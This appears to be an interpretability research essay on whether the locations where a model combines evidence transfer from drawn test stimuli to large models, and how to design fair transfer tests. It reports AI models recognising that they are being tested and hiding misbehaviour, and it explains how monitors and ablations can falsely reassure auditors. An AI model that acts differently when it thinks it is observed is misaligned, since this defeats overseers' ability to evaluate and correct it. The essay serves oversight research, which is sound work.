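In the replies to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter objected that demanding a plan for impact steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would lead to. Another answered that most progress comes from incremental work. They disagree about how to choose research in general, and evidence about grouping can't resolve that. But both commenters should want to test whether the location of integration found on drawings holds in a large model, since that is an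 empirical question.

### What an auditor would need

A safety auditor may want to know where a model combines scattered evidence. For example, a model might work out that it is being tested from an implausible company name at the top of a long file and a password left conveniently near the end. Neither clue is conclusive, so the model has to combine them. If the auditor knew where this happened, they could monitor that part of the model during use, or disable it to see how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

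The concern that these tasks make integration too easy to locate is real. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but Google DeepMind recounts that the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

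They did this with a single vector derived from one contrasting pair of prompts and a very incomplete understanding of the model. An auditor therefore doesn't always need a location, but does need one to claim that a model has *not* combined certain evidence, or that disabling a component has stopped it from doing so. For both claims, the location has to hold on the documents and images the model processes in use, not just on drawn curves or lists of invented names.

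Locating integration in the wrong place would mainly cause false reassurance. Suppose a monitor reads head A and catches 95% of cases in synthetic tests, where A always combines the evidence. On real documents, A combines it in only 40% of cases, and head B does so in the rest. Of 1,000 documents in which the model combines the evidence, the monitor would flag 380 and miss 620, and no one could tell this from the synthetic results.

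Ablation can mislead in the same way. If the auditor removes A and B takes over, the model's behaviour stays the same, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that it didn't depend on combining the clues. The opposite error can occur if A also helps the model read ordinary text. Removing A could then change the behaviour for unrelated reasons, and the auditor would attribute the behaviour to a process that played no part in it.

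Checking only the most convenient sign of success adds to the risk. Google DeepMind reports that many of the vectors tried on Sonnet 4.5 stopped it from mentioning tests in writing but didn't bring out the misbehaviour the researchers sought. An auditor who checked only for written mentions would have counted all of these vectors as equally successful.

### Requirements for a fair transfer test

A fair test must be able to fail, so researchers should choose the sites before they see any results on natural inputs. Heads in different models don't correspond, so researchers can't copy a list of heads from a small network, but they can fix the rule for choosing them. They would run drawn curves through the large model, score its heads, choose a cutoff, and publish the list along with the predicted size of the effect. Żukowska and colleagues also recommend judging a circuit by a different measure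 from the one used to select it, so that the selection doesn't guarantee the result.

The test inputs should be natural and require the connection in question. For grouping, that means judgements about two marked points on a photograph, with distances matched and colour and texture as uninformative as possible. Removing the chosen heads should do the most harm when the points are far apart. Researchers should repeat the same ablation on drawn curves in the same model. If it does no harm on the curves either, a null result on photographs is uninformative, because the ablation may have been too weak.

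Random controls should match the chosen heads in number, layer and, ideally, the typical size of their output. They should also exclude every other head that passes the cutoff, because the controls are supposed to lack such heads. The number of controls also matters. If the chosen set does more damage than each of 19 random sets, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 20. A researcher who tries 12 layers and reports the best one needs a stricter standard, 0.05 / 12, or 1 in 240, which takes 239 random sets per layer. Tartaglini and Lepori used 20, which would have been enough if they had named a single layer in advance.

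Finally, researchers need to remove heads jointly in growing groups, for example 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 from the published list, and compare the results with removing random groups of the same sizes. If integration happens in only one head, most of the drop in accuracy should come when that head is removed. If several heads are interchangeable, accuracy should stay level until the last of them is removed, then drop. Restoring the same groups in a run without the signal would identify cases where heads supply separate parts. If accuracy on distant points holds up after the largest group is removed, but performance on drawn curves collapses, the model must be grouping photographed objects somewhere that tests on the drawings didn't identify.
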